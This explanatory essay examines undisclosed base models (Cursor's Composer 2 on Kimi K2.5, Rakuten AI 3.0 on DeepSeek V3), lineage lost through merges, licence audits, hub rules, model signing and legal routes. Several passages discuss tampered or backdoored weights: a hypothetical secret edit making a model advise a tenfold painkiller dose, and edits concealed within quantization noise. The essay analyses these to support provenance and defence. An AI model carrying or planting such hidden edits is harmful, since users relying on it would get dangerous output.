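Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the American company Anysphere. On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for the previous version and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

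According to a letter to Anysphere from the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), Cursor said at launch that it had made Composer 2 by "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning". Continued pretraining extends a model's broad early training with more text, in this case mostly code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training rewards good results. Cursor did not say whose base model it was.

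Within hours, a developer examining traffic to Cursor's servers found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI. The committees took this detail from a Medium post, but The Decoder credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. In both accounts, Cursor confirmed the base model only after others had found it.

On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The account said that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation" for Composer 2, and that Cursor was using it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor compared candidates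 on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they tracked changing information. It also considered how efficiently it could run them.

Sanger's word "miss" suggests an oversight, but the launch announcement mentioned a base model, so simple forgetfulness is not a very convincing explanation. The Decoder suggests that Cursor probably didn't want to admit it couldn't build a frontier model by itself, but that is a guess. Cursor could also have worried about how its many American business customers would react to a Chinese base.

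If the developer's terms determine what is legitimate, Composer 2 seems to have been legitimate from the start. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, but Moonshot and its partners have not published their agreement, which may have different terms. Moonshot, the party with a right to complain, sent congratulations.

Cursor sold Composer 2 as a service and never published the weights. It was therefore not strictly a downloadable modified checkpoint, and customers could not compare its weights with Kimi's. They learned about the base because Cursor had left a revealing name in its traffic. A more careful company might have kept the base secret for much longer.

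### What a quarter of the compute means

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computation used to train the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. If Robinson is right, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot did, which is a good answer to the claim that Cursor simply renamed Kimi.

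Compute is a poor measure of what Composer 2 inherited. Training started from Moonshot's weights, however long it continued afterwards. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into generating attempts at the tasks rather than adjusting the weights. European Union guidance uses compute to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties, which is a separate question from what the modified model inherited.

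An experiment in Cursor's technical report is some evidence that the starting point still matters after heavy training. The researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before the reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned afterwards. This doesn't show that a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would survive in Composer 2, because the researchers measured skill and used only three copies of one model. But it would be rash to assume that later training erases whatever came before.

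### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

Two days before Cursor's launch, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0, whose training a Japanese government programme had partly funded. In its press release, Rakuten (2026) called the model "Japan's largest high-performance AI model" and said it had developed it by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research. The press release didn't mention DeepSeek.

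Developers soon looked at the configuration file, which records the model's architecture. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3" and that the model's 61 layers and other dimensions matched those of DeepSeek V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, also reports the "deepseek_v3" entry. Neither site is a strong source, but Rakuten's own model card supports their reports. It lists 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), the same figures as DeepSeek V3 (Rakuten, 2026).

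Rakuten probably built Rakuten AI 3.0 from DeepSeek V3's weights. KOCPC concludes that the model is DeepSeek V3 repackaged, but the configuration doesn't prove that, because Rakuten could have copied only the architecture, as OpenLLaMA's makers did. Rakuten's press release describes the model as "fine-tuned", which could mean that it was fine-tuned from an earlier Rakuten model. Still, it would be odd for Rakuten to pay to train a model of this size from scratch and then thank the open-source community instead of advertising the achievement. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them, as Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does for other models, could show whether Rakuten started from DeepSeek's.

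The dispute over the licence is harder to resolve. According to KOCPC, Rakuten deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence, published the model under Apache 2.0 and added a notice file after people complained. This sequence of events rests on KOCPC's word, and it also matters which version of DeepSeek V3 Rakuten used:

- DeepSeek (2023) wrote its own model licence, which restricts what people may do with a model, and the original V3 of December 2024 came under it. If Rakuten started there, the Apache label told users that they had more freedom than DeepSeek had given them.
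- DeepSeek released an improved V3 in March 2025 under the MIT licence, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports. If Rakuten started from this version, it could put its own work under Apache 2.0 but had to keep DeepSeek's copyright and permission notice with the files.

Adding the notice late would have repaired most of the damage in the MIT case, but it would have helped less for people who read only the model card. In July 2026, the card still listed Rakuten as the developer and did not mention a base model.

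Japanese taxpayers might have a separate complaint. Adapting a Chinese model to Japanese can be a sensible use of public money, but it is a different project from training a large model in Japan, and the press release didn't make clear which one they had paid for. Rakuten may well have told the officials privately which it was.

### The accusation against Upstage

A publisher who claims to have trained a model independently may also be telling the truth. In January 2026 the Korean start-up Upstage defended its model Solar Open 100B against a rival's claim that it was really a Chinese model. Upstage had entered the model in a government project whose rules required teams to train from scratch.

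Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, made the accusation on 1 January. He had compared Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and KoreaTechDesk reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their LayerNorm parameters. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes him as calling it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy was submitted to a taxpayer-funded project.

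A 96.8% similarity between LayerNorm parameters is weaker evidence of a shared origin than it would seem from Bin Adil and Aamir's test, where unrelated models scored 0.003. These parameters are a tiny part of a model and rescale the numbers that pass between layers. Most weights are scattered around zero, so in unrelated models the positive and negative products cancel out and the cosine similarity is close to zero. The scaling parameters usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so their products add up, and the similarity can be high even between unrelated models.

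Suppose that the scaling parameters in two unrelated models both have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For long lists of numbers, their cosine similarity will be about

μ² / (μ² + σ²).

Setting this equal to 0.968 gives σ/μ ≈ 0.18, so two unrelated models would reach 96.8% if their scaling parameters typically varied by about 18% around the average. An investigator can avoid most of this problem by subtracting the mean from each list before comparing them, or by comparing the much larger matrices, where unrelated models score near zero.

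Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage responded the next day by disclosing the model's entire training record at a public session in Seoul. Such a record is good evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch, because an untrained model's predictions are close to random. With 200,000 possible tokens, its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, starts at about ln(200,000) ≈ 12.2. A model that starts from another's trained weights usually has a far lower initial loss. Someone could forge a graph of the loss, but forging a matching series of saved checkpoints would be much harder.

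Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, and it reworded its licence notice to credit the source properly, according to Digital Today. That code was not evidence that Upstage had taken anyone's weights. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification.

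Ko's accusation is also a reason for caution about the Rakuten case, because shared settings and a single high percentage can both have innocent explanations. It also shows how a company with good records can clear its name.

### What customers lose when they don't know the base

The strongest reason to disclose the base model is that other people have tested it. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked flaws in code generated by DeepSeek to politically sensitive words in the prompt. Someone who knows that a coding assistant was built on DeepSeek can look up this research and run the same test. If researchers find a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 next year, customers of a product with a hidden Kimi base won't know that their product may have it too.

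A derivative may not have inherited its base model's flaw, but the refusals in the quantized R1 1776 are a reason to check. People can check only if they know which base model was used.

Some customers also have political or legal reasons to care about the base. The two committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They recommended barring such models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A contractor who bought Composer 2 on launch day would have broken such a rule without any way of knowing. Days before the report, Reuters reported in a story carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that the administration was considering making American companies disclose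 their use of Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

The committees' report is stronger evidence that governments care where a model comes from than that Chinese models are dangerous. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks. The committees warned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems, and Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system, wherever its developer is based. He finds it reassuring that the delivery company DoorDash, for example, treats its models' outputs as untrusted.

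People can also easily confuse where a model's weights come from with where their data goes. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American servers without sending anything to China. Airbnb says it does this with the Chinese models it uses. Learning that a model is built on Kimi therefore gives customers a reason to ask how it behaves, but doesn't show that Moonshot can read their code.

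Even so, Anysphere evidently accepts that the base model matters to its business. According to the report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, it told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk".

### Missing credit and hidden behaviour

Someone who holds the concealment view could argue that hiding the base model is an obvious case of tampering. Cursor knew about the base, many of its customers would have wanted to know, and it could have told them in one sentence. The view also covers anything the publisher knows is in the release, and Composer 2's weights came from Kimi's.

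But hiding the base misleads people in a different way from hiding a change. Users who found Mithril Security's unlabelled gpt-j-6B would have relied on what they knew about the original, some of which was no longer true. People who tried Composer 2 in March had no original in mind, so they judged it on its benchmark scores and how well it wrote their code. Naming Kimi as the base would not have made either more informative. These users were missing useful information, but there is no evidence that the model behaved differently from how Cursor described it.

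Crediting the base model wouldn't make up for hiding a flaw, either. Suppose Cursor had discovered that Composer 2 wrote weak encryption in certain situations, a flaw inherited from its base model, and told no one. Customers would be at risk even if Cursor had prominently displayed "Built on Kimi K2.5". If Cursor had instead disclosed the flaw but not the base model, customers could protect themselves, and only Moonshot would lose out, by not getting credit.

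Hiding the base model seems to be a labelling problem, not tampering. Supermarkets sell own-brand biscuits without naming the factory that baked them. Few shoppers mind, and nobody calls it tampering, but the packet has to disclose nuts because they could badly hurt some people. Similarly, a Chinese base model matters little to most of Cursor's customers, but a contractor whom the law forbids to use one needs to know about it. That contractor has a serious complaint about the label, and would have the same complaint about a model that Moonshot had trained impeccably and nobody had modified.

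Falsely claiming to have trained a model from scratch is worse than not disclosing its base model. If Ko had been right, Upstage would have deceived the government about whether it qualified for the project, and people would have had good reason to doubt its other claims. Officials could have removed the company from the project for that alone, without showing that Solar Open did anything unexpected.

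The two cases also differ in what people had to do once they learned the truth. Anyone who found out about the trojan in Mir2k's files had to delete them, while most Composer 2 customers could keep using the same model after Sanger admitted that it had a Kimi base.

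## Whether disclosure survives merges and repeated fine-tuning

A model's ancestry can be lost even when nobody means to hide it. Even if every publisher in a chain of merges and fine-tunes describes their own step accurately, the person who downloads the last model may never learn that one of its ancestors had its safety training removed.

### How a lineage disappears without anyone lying

It can happen in several ordinary ways:

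- Publishers name only the immediate parent. This is accurate, but a reader who wants to know the grandparent has to open the parent's page and hope that its publisher did the same.
- A publisher deletes or renames the parent. The name on the child's card may then lead nowhere, or to a different model if someone else has registered a deleted account's name.
- Someone merges several models and lists only some of them. They may have forgotten one, or used a private model that has no page to link to.
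- Someone converts a model to another format and uploads the files without the original card.

Incomplete records are normal on Hugging Face. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models that were on the site in January 2025. More than half of the licence and derivation-method entries were empty, even on some heavily downloaded models.

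### A merge of a merge

Suppose a hobbyist averages two models, A and B, in equal parts and publishes the result as D. Someone else then averages D equally with a third model, C, and publishes E. In terms of weights,

D = ½A + ½B

E = ½D + ½C = ¼A + ¼B + ½C.

Suppose model D is an equal merge of A and B, and model E is an equal merge of D and C. E is then a quarter A, a quarter B and half C, and its card truthfully lists two parents, D and C. A reader can find A and B by opening D's page, but if D's maker has deleted that page, nothing on the hub connects E to half of what went into it. If every parent were itself a merge of two models, a model made by five rounds of merging could combine 32 original models while its card listed only two parents.

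A model given a quarter of the weight in a merge can pass on a tampered behaviour in full or not at all. Suppose that A, B and C are fine-tunes of the same base, and that someone has edited A as Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B. The edit adds (v · x)u to the output of one layer in A, but only ¼(v · x)u in the merged model E. This smaller addition may still be enough to make E choose "Gagarin" over "Armstrong", in which case users get the full false answer, or it may fall just short, in which case the false answer disappears.

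The same ancestor can also enter a merge twice. If C were a fine-tune of A that had kept the edit, the edit's strength in E would be ¼ + ½ = ¾. The makers of D and E could both have correctly listed the models they merged without noticing this, because finding it requires tracing every branch back.

### The odds of a complete chain

Suppose a model is five steps from its original ancestor, and each publisher along the way has a probability of 0.8 of declaring the parent, independently of the others. The probability that the whole chain is on record is

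0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Two chains in three would have a gap, even if four publishers in five declared the parent. To get complete records for 90% of such chains, each publisher would have to declare the parent about 98% of the time. Merges make this harder because a merged model has more than one parent, so a single step can add several links. E is two steps from A, but its ancestry has four links. If each link had a 0.8 chance of being declared, all four would be on record about 41% of the time.

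Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. One person often makes several steps in a row, and careful publishers may prefer well-documented parents. Both would raise the share of complete chains above 33%, but not above 80%, because a chain can't be complete more often than any one of its links.

The 0.8 is also an assumption, and the real rate could be lower. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, of which 568,496, or 29.6%, declared a base model. That is a share of all models, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. If about 37% of the models on the site were derivatives, 80% of derivatives would have declared a parent. If half were derivatives, the rate would be about 59%, and a five-step chain would be complete about 7% of the time. The true share of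 derivatives is hard to establish because an undeclared derivative looks like an original model in the records.

Hand-checked data are better on this point but cover only popular models. Longpre and colleagues had annotators look up each model's origins, using papers and code repositories when the model card wasn't enough. Weighted by downloads, the most common kind of derivation was fine-tuning on labelled examples (21%), followed by continued pretraining (16%). Merges accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

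The figures for merges probably understate how many people use merged weights. The annotators recorded only the methods used in a model's latest derivation, so a quantized copy of a merge would count as a quantization.

They applied a similar rule to training data. A fine-tune counted as disclosing its data if its publisher named the fine-tuning data, even if the base model's training data was undisclosed. By this generous standard, models with disclosed and publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. The share would be lower if every ancestor also had to disclose its data.

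### What the licence audits measured

Researchers have followed licences more closely than any other part of a model's history. *Permissive-Washing* covers 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application on GitHub that uses the model. The chains include 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

To measure whether credit survives, the researchers started with the few datasets and models that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. They looked for the same notice in whatever people had built from them. They ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, but a reworded notice would count as lost.

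Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, looked at licence labels instead. They traced 232,270 chains of the same kind across 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications, and sorted the licences into categories by what they require. "Share-alike" licences, for example, require people to pass on the same terms. They counted a category as surviving a link if the later item still had it. The survival rates for labels come from the 87,639 chains in which every item had a recognized licence.

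| Link | Copyright notices kept | Licence categories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 16 of 58 (27.6%) | 65.4% |
| Model to model | Not measured | Not measured |
| Model to application | 121 of 2,104 (5.8%) | 86.4% |

The empty row matters most for merges and repeated fine-tuning. *Don't Trust the Label* excludes models that served only as bases for other models, so that every chain has exactly two links. Neither of the other rows is a sound estimate for the missing one. The 27.6% is also imprecise because it comes from only 58 links.

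How often licence labels survived varied widely by category. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category with heavier obligations survived less than 7% of the time, usually because the later item had a permissive label. Licences written for AI models, which often forbid certain uses, survived in only 4.2% of the links from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications built on it that had a recognized licence, 314 didn't keep its licence category.

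Not all of these losses are violations. An application's licence normally covers only the application's own code. If an MIT-licensed program downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face at runtime, the MIT label isn't a claim about StarCoder, and the program's developer may not have redistributed the model. The same goes for many of the applications that lack the model's copyright notice. People who use such a program may still never learn of StarCoder's restrictions, which is a loss of information. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds the models trained on it, and *Permissive-Washing* explicitly leaves that question open.

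Later publishers can't pass on licence information they never received. In *Don't Trust the Label*, 62.3% of all chains included at least one item with no declared or recognizable licence, and 88.8% of the chains that began with such a dataset led to a model with a definite licence. A few popular datasets accounted for most of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked, with the top tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5%. Adding clear terms to a small number of popular datasets would therefore help more than reminding thousands of hobbyists to declare a licence.

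There is some evidence about links between models, but it concerns conflicting licences, not lost notices. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 models and 708 datasets, following declared base models until there were none left. They found at least one conflict in 52% of supply chains. That figure combines all three kinds of link, and their broad definition of a conflict includes missing licences and some pairings of MIT with Apache 2.0, which developers routinely combine. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 60 problems that the researchers reported to projects.

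Ajibode and colleagues looked only at chains of models. They judged 34.8% of the licence patterns in these chains incompatible, most often because a model licensed for non-commercial use had a descendant that allowed commercial use. A pattern is a sequence of licences that can occur in one chain or in thousands, so this percentage doesn't measure how many models have a conflict.

### Working out what the records leave out

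Researchers can fill some of the gaps by examining the models. Ajibode and colleagues built a tool that predicts five missing entries, including the licence and the method of derivation, from the setting names in a model's configuration file and the tags on its page. These names and tags change in regular ways when people adapt a model. For example, a derivative often loses general text-generation settings, such as "temperature", and gains settings for a particular task or for quantization.

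It predicted the model type, such as GPT-2, correctly 97.7% of the time and the task label 91.3% of the time. Neither figure measures how accurately it recognizes merges. The researchers identified merges by searching names, tags and cards for words such as "merged" and "fusion", but on Hugging Face, "merged" often means someone folded an adapter into its own base model, which involves only one parent model.

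Filling in the missing information raised the number of traceable chains of derivation methods from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had seemed isolated turned out to belong to longer chains. But the added steps are predictions, and the tool predicts what kind of step someone took, not which parent model is missing. A predicted licence may be what the publisher would have chosen, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

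The configuration file sometimes preserves the parent's name by accident. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, which includes the entry "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". Software commonly writes this entry when it loads a model for further training. However, the entry can identify at most one ancestor, and it may only give the name of a folder on the publisher's computer.

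Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, tried to identify the ancestors themselves. Their method takes a model of unknown origin and a list of candidate ancestors:

1. It gives all the models the same unfinished sentences and records how often each candidate predicts the same next word as the unknown model. A variant compares the meanings of the predictions.
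2. It finds the closest candidate and tests whether that candidate is closer than chance would explain. To see what chance can produce, it repeatedly shuffles the scores among the candidates.
3. If the candidate passes, the method adds it to the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

The procedure is designed to produce a set that includes every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of tests. It contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

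Those error rates don't cover merges. Qiu and colleagues mention merging as a reason for the method, but the family trees in this test came from models that their publishers had declared to be fine-tunes. The two true ancestors were a parent and a grandparent, not two models that had been merged. None of the 455 models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and there were too few three-step chains to test. Similarity also faded with each generation, so distant ancestors should be harder to find.

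The 95% guarantee may not hold for merges either, because its proof assumes that all true ancestors are equally close to the unknown model. In E, C has twice the weight of A or B and would probably be closer than either. A separate result requires only that every ancestor be clearly closer than every unrelated model. This is more realistic, but it could still fail for an ancestor with a small share of the merge. No such method can find an ancestor that isn't on the list of candidates.

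If someone knows the recipe for a merge, the weights can reveal more. Suppose D's maker has deleted it, but C is still available and E's card says that E is an equal average of C and D. Rearranging the formula gives

D = 2E − C,

so anyone can reconstruct D, apart from small rounding errors, and compare it with A, B and other candidates. Without the proportions, or without C, this simple calculation doesn't work. A merger who writes one line about the proportions therefore makes it much easier for other people to repair the record later.

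### An altered ancestor and an honest merger

Suppose the maker of A secretly edited it to recommend ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The makers of D and E don't know this. They list their models' ingredients correctly, but E still gives the same dangerous advice as A.

E is then a tampered file with an innocent publisher, as when a volunteer uploads a quantized copy without knowing that it writes insecure code. The maker of A deserves the blame for E as well, because anyone who publishes weights for others to build on can expect that some people will.

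A merge differs from a copy, however, because it produces a new model. E might recommend the right dose because the edit is too weak at a quarter of its strength. Calling E tampered would then warn people about a danger it doesn't pose, although its maker should still mention A's history after learning about it. A later merge could bring the problem back. Averaging E equally with A, for example, would raise A's share from a quarter to five eighths.

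A, B and C could also all recommend the right dose while their average doesn't. In that case E is defective, but nobody has tampered with anything. Only the person who merged the models could have caught the error before release.

People who merge models can't inspect billions of weights, so it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for every hidden flaw in an ancestor. But they can list each model they used with its version and share of the merge, copy the ancestry they know about onto the new model card instead of relying on links, keep the parents' notices, and state which tests they ran. Someone who offers E as a medical assistant should also test its advice on doses. A hobbyist who skips the record-keeping is careless rather than dishonest, but the missing records make a hidden edit harder to trace.

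Jewitt and colleagues divide responsibility for licences in a similar way. They want model publishers to declare the licences of their training data, and people who build on a model to check its sources and treat a missing declaration as a risk. They also advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restrict access, because labels often get lost.

When the work is divided, everyone may assume somebody else has done it. Ajibode and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Widder and Nafus, who found that AI engineers tended to see ethical responsibilities as belonging elsewhere in the supply chain. Asking the people upstream may not help much, since half of the licensing discussions that Wang and colleagues studied on models' Hugging Face pages were still unresolved after two years.

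Good records matter most once someone discovers the edit in A, because people then need to trace A's descendants. With the assumed probability of 0.8 per step, the hub's records would connect A to only about a third of the models five steps below it. The makers of the others might never hear about the edit, and they wouldn't be at fault for leaving their models online. E's maker would be at fault for leaving the page unchanged after hearing about the edit and confirming that E gives the wrong dose.

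## How model hubs and the law treat disputed releases

Suppose someone discovers that a merged model recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and its publisher ignores their messages. They can report the model to the hub, and in some cases somebody can take the publisher to court. Hubs and courts each apply their own rules, with different criteria, and neither has to decide whether the release is "tampered".

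### What Hugging Face forbids

The broadest rule in Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) is that content "must not be misleading or unlawful". It doesn't mention intent, so it can cover a false name or an undisclosed change even if the publisher made an honest mistake. Uploaders must also have the right to post what they upload, and nobody may remove a reference to the licence that came with it. Someone who breaks Meta's Llama licence may therefore also be breaking their agreement with the hub.

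A separate content policy covers deception more narrowly, banning "fraudulent, or intentionally deceptive Content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This rule would prohibit a secretly edited drug dose but not a misplaced decimal point in the training data. The policy also bans malicious code, however it is labeled, according to *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent site that tracks companies' terms. That ban covers the models with malware that Hugging Face removed in May and November 2026.

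Hugging Face can use its rules on misleading content and intellectual property against an account that imitates a developer. The code-hosting site GitHub has a more specific rule against misleading people with a "deceptively similar username, organization name, or other namespace", which describes EleuterAI. GitHub adds that a similar name isn't necessarily impersonation and that it considers the context. This is sensible, since most of the models that researchers flagged on Hugging Face for imitative names showed no other suspicious signs.

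A Hugging Face co-founder once cited a ban on impersonation without consent when removing a model, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. But the model imitated the Chinese president's voice, not another publisher, and similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

Hugging Face openly hosts thousands of safety-removed models, so it evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. Their publishers could still breach one clause of its content policy. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Training a model to refuse such requests is one such step, and these publishers have deliberately undone it. However, ConductAtlas labels this a rule for Australian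 users, so it may not apply to everyone.

GitHub has been more explicit. In a reply to a comment on its policy, it wrote that it would generally allow uncensored models for research, but not projects made specifically to produce disinformation or sexual images of people without their consent. It looks at how a project is configured, marketed and documented. This is close to judging by intent, and much of the evidence is the project's own description, which a careful publisher can easily make respectable.

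### Reporting and removal

Hugging Face gives some organizations a "verified" badge. The badge helps people avoid impostors because it is evidence of who runs an account, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested the account's models. Most hobbyists don't have one, so its absence proves little. The base-model tag is even weaker evidence because the uploader fills it in.

Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page by choosing "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" or "other" and writing an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. A public report can warn other users before Hugging Face acts, but it also alerts an attacker that someone has noticed the tampering.

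Hugging Face can respond by lowering a model's ranking, disabling access to it, removing it or suspending the account. Under its terms, it can remove content at its sole discretion if it has "a concern", so it doesn't have to prove a breach or establish why the publisher changed the model. Publishers can complain to the company or go to a certified body that settles such disputes out of court. For intellectual property removals, the publisher can send a counter-notice, and the person who complained then has 14 US business days to take legal action.

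These powers help only if somebody notices the problem. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, describes Hugging Face as relying heavily on user reports. It traced 3,820 archived model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Only 11.68% of the repositories with such models had the site's "Not For All Audiences" mark. Most of the 942 lacked a meaningful model card, and a user who finds a file with no description has little reason to report it.

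In a July 2026 letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how it enforces its rules on sexual deepfakes. She cited a review of nearly 500 apps on the site, of which only 3% showed signs of moderating their output. Hugging Face had reportedly responded to similar criticism by saying it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. The letter doesn't address derivatives, which are harder to monitor because people usually run them outside the hub.

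### What a signature proves

Signing lets users check the publisher of a release without relying on the hub. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard format for it, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings files, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
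2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Alternatively, a service called Sigstore can tie the signature to an existing login, such as an email account.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. With Sigstore, the user also has to enter the identity they expect.

Since one signature covers the whole list, changing the chat template makes verification fail even if the weights are untouched. Checking the hash of the weights alone would not detect that change.

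A signature check needs to include the expected signer's identity. EleuterAI could have signed its edited GPT-J-6B with a valid signature of its own, and only a user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have found out. Signature checks also can't detect malicious content that the signer added. Mir2k could have signed the clean chat templates and then the malicious ones two days later.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The coalition wants publishers to sign other claims too, such as which dataset they used or how the model scored on a benchmark. A signed claim can still be false, but the publisher can't later deny making it, and users can stop trusting that publisher.

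Anyone who fine-tunes a signed model has to sign the result again, because the old signature no longer matches. A failed signature check, like a hash mismatch, therefore doesn't show whether a model was tampered with or just fine-tuned.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Fewer people seem to check signatures than add them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto servers, found that enforcing signatures on download was still manual.

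The developer's signature covers a model's original weights, while the person who quantizes them can sign only the new file. Linking the two requires repeating the quantization and getting an identical result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which had usable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment.

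They then tried to remake files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. Using only the model cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. Two missing details explained most of the failures. One was a compiler setting that affects how the computer rounds when it multiplies and adds. The other, for some models, was a list of which parts to store at which precision. With both details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another.

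Someone who repeats a quantization and gets a different hash may just have used a different compiler. An attacker can exploit this uncertainty. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a seven-billion-parameter model, could pass as honest variation. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. They recommend exact reproduction over statistical testing, and a single compiler setting gave identical results on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

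### Who can bring a legal claim

No well-known court decision deals with a disputed model derivative, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about software and other goods. The table shows the main legal options under American law.

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to prove | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark infringement or false designation of origin | The business whose name or mark is at stake | A valid mark, and likely confusion about who made or approved the product | False attribution |
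| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state officials and often consumers under state laws | For the FTC, a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Concealed change |
| Contract | Usually a party to the agreement, such as the developer or the hub | An agreement and a breach, plus a loss if they want compensation | Breach of terms |
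| Copyright | The copyright owner | Ownership of a protected work, and copying that the licence doesn't allow | Breach of terms |
| Computer crime | Prosecutors, and some victims with large enough losses | Usually intentional damage or unauthorized access to a computer | Intent |

OpenAI would have a strong trademark claim against whoever published the fake *privacy-filter*. It wouldn't need to prove intent to confuse anyone, although evidence of it would help. Users who ran the malware couldn't bring the same claim, because federal courts reserve it for plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales.

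A developer is in a weaker position when someone else releases its model under a new name and hides where it came from. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had re-edited a television series whose copyright had expired and sold the videos as its own product. The US Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the content in them. A publisher that hides its base model could likewise argue that it produced its own files. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to downloads, but it makes it hard to base a false-designation claim on missing credit.

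Consumer-protection law most closely matches the concealment view, because it covers omissions as well as false statements. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company could be liable for a misleading description it believed. That standard is stricter than the version of the concealment view that counts only changes the releaser knew about. But the law regulates commerce, so a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tune may fall outside it. European rules on misleading omissions likewise apply to traders who deal with consumers.

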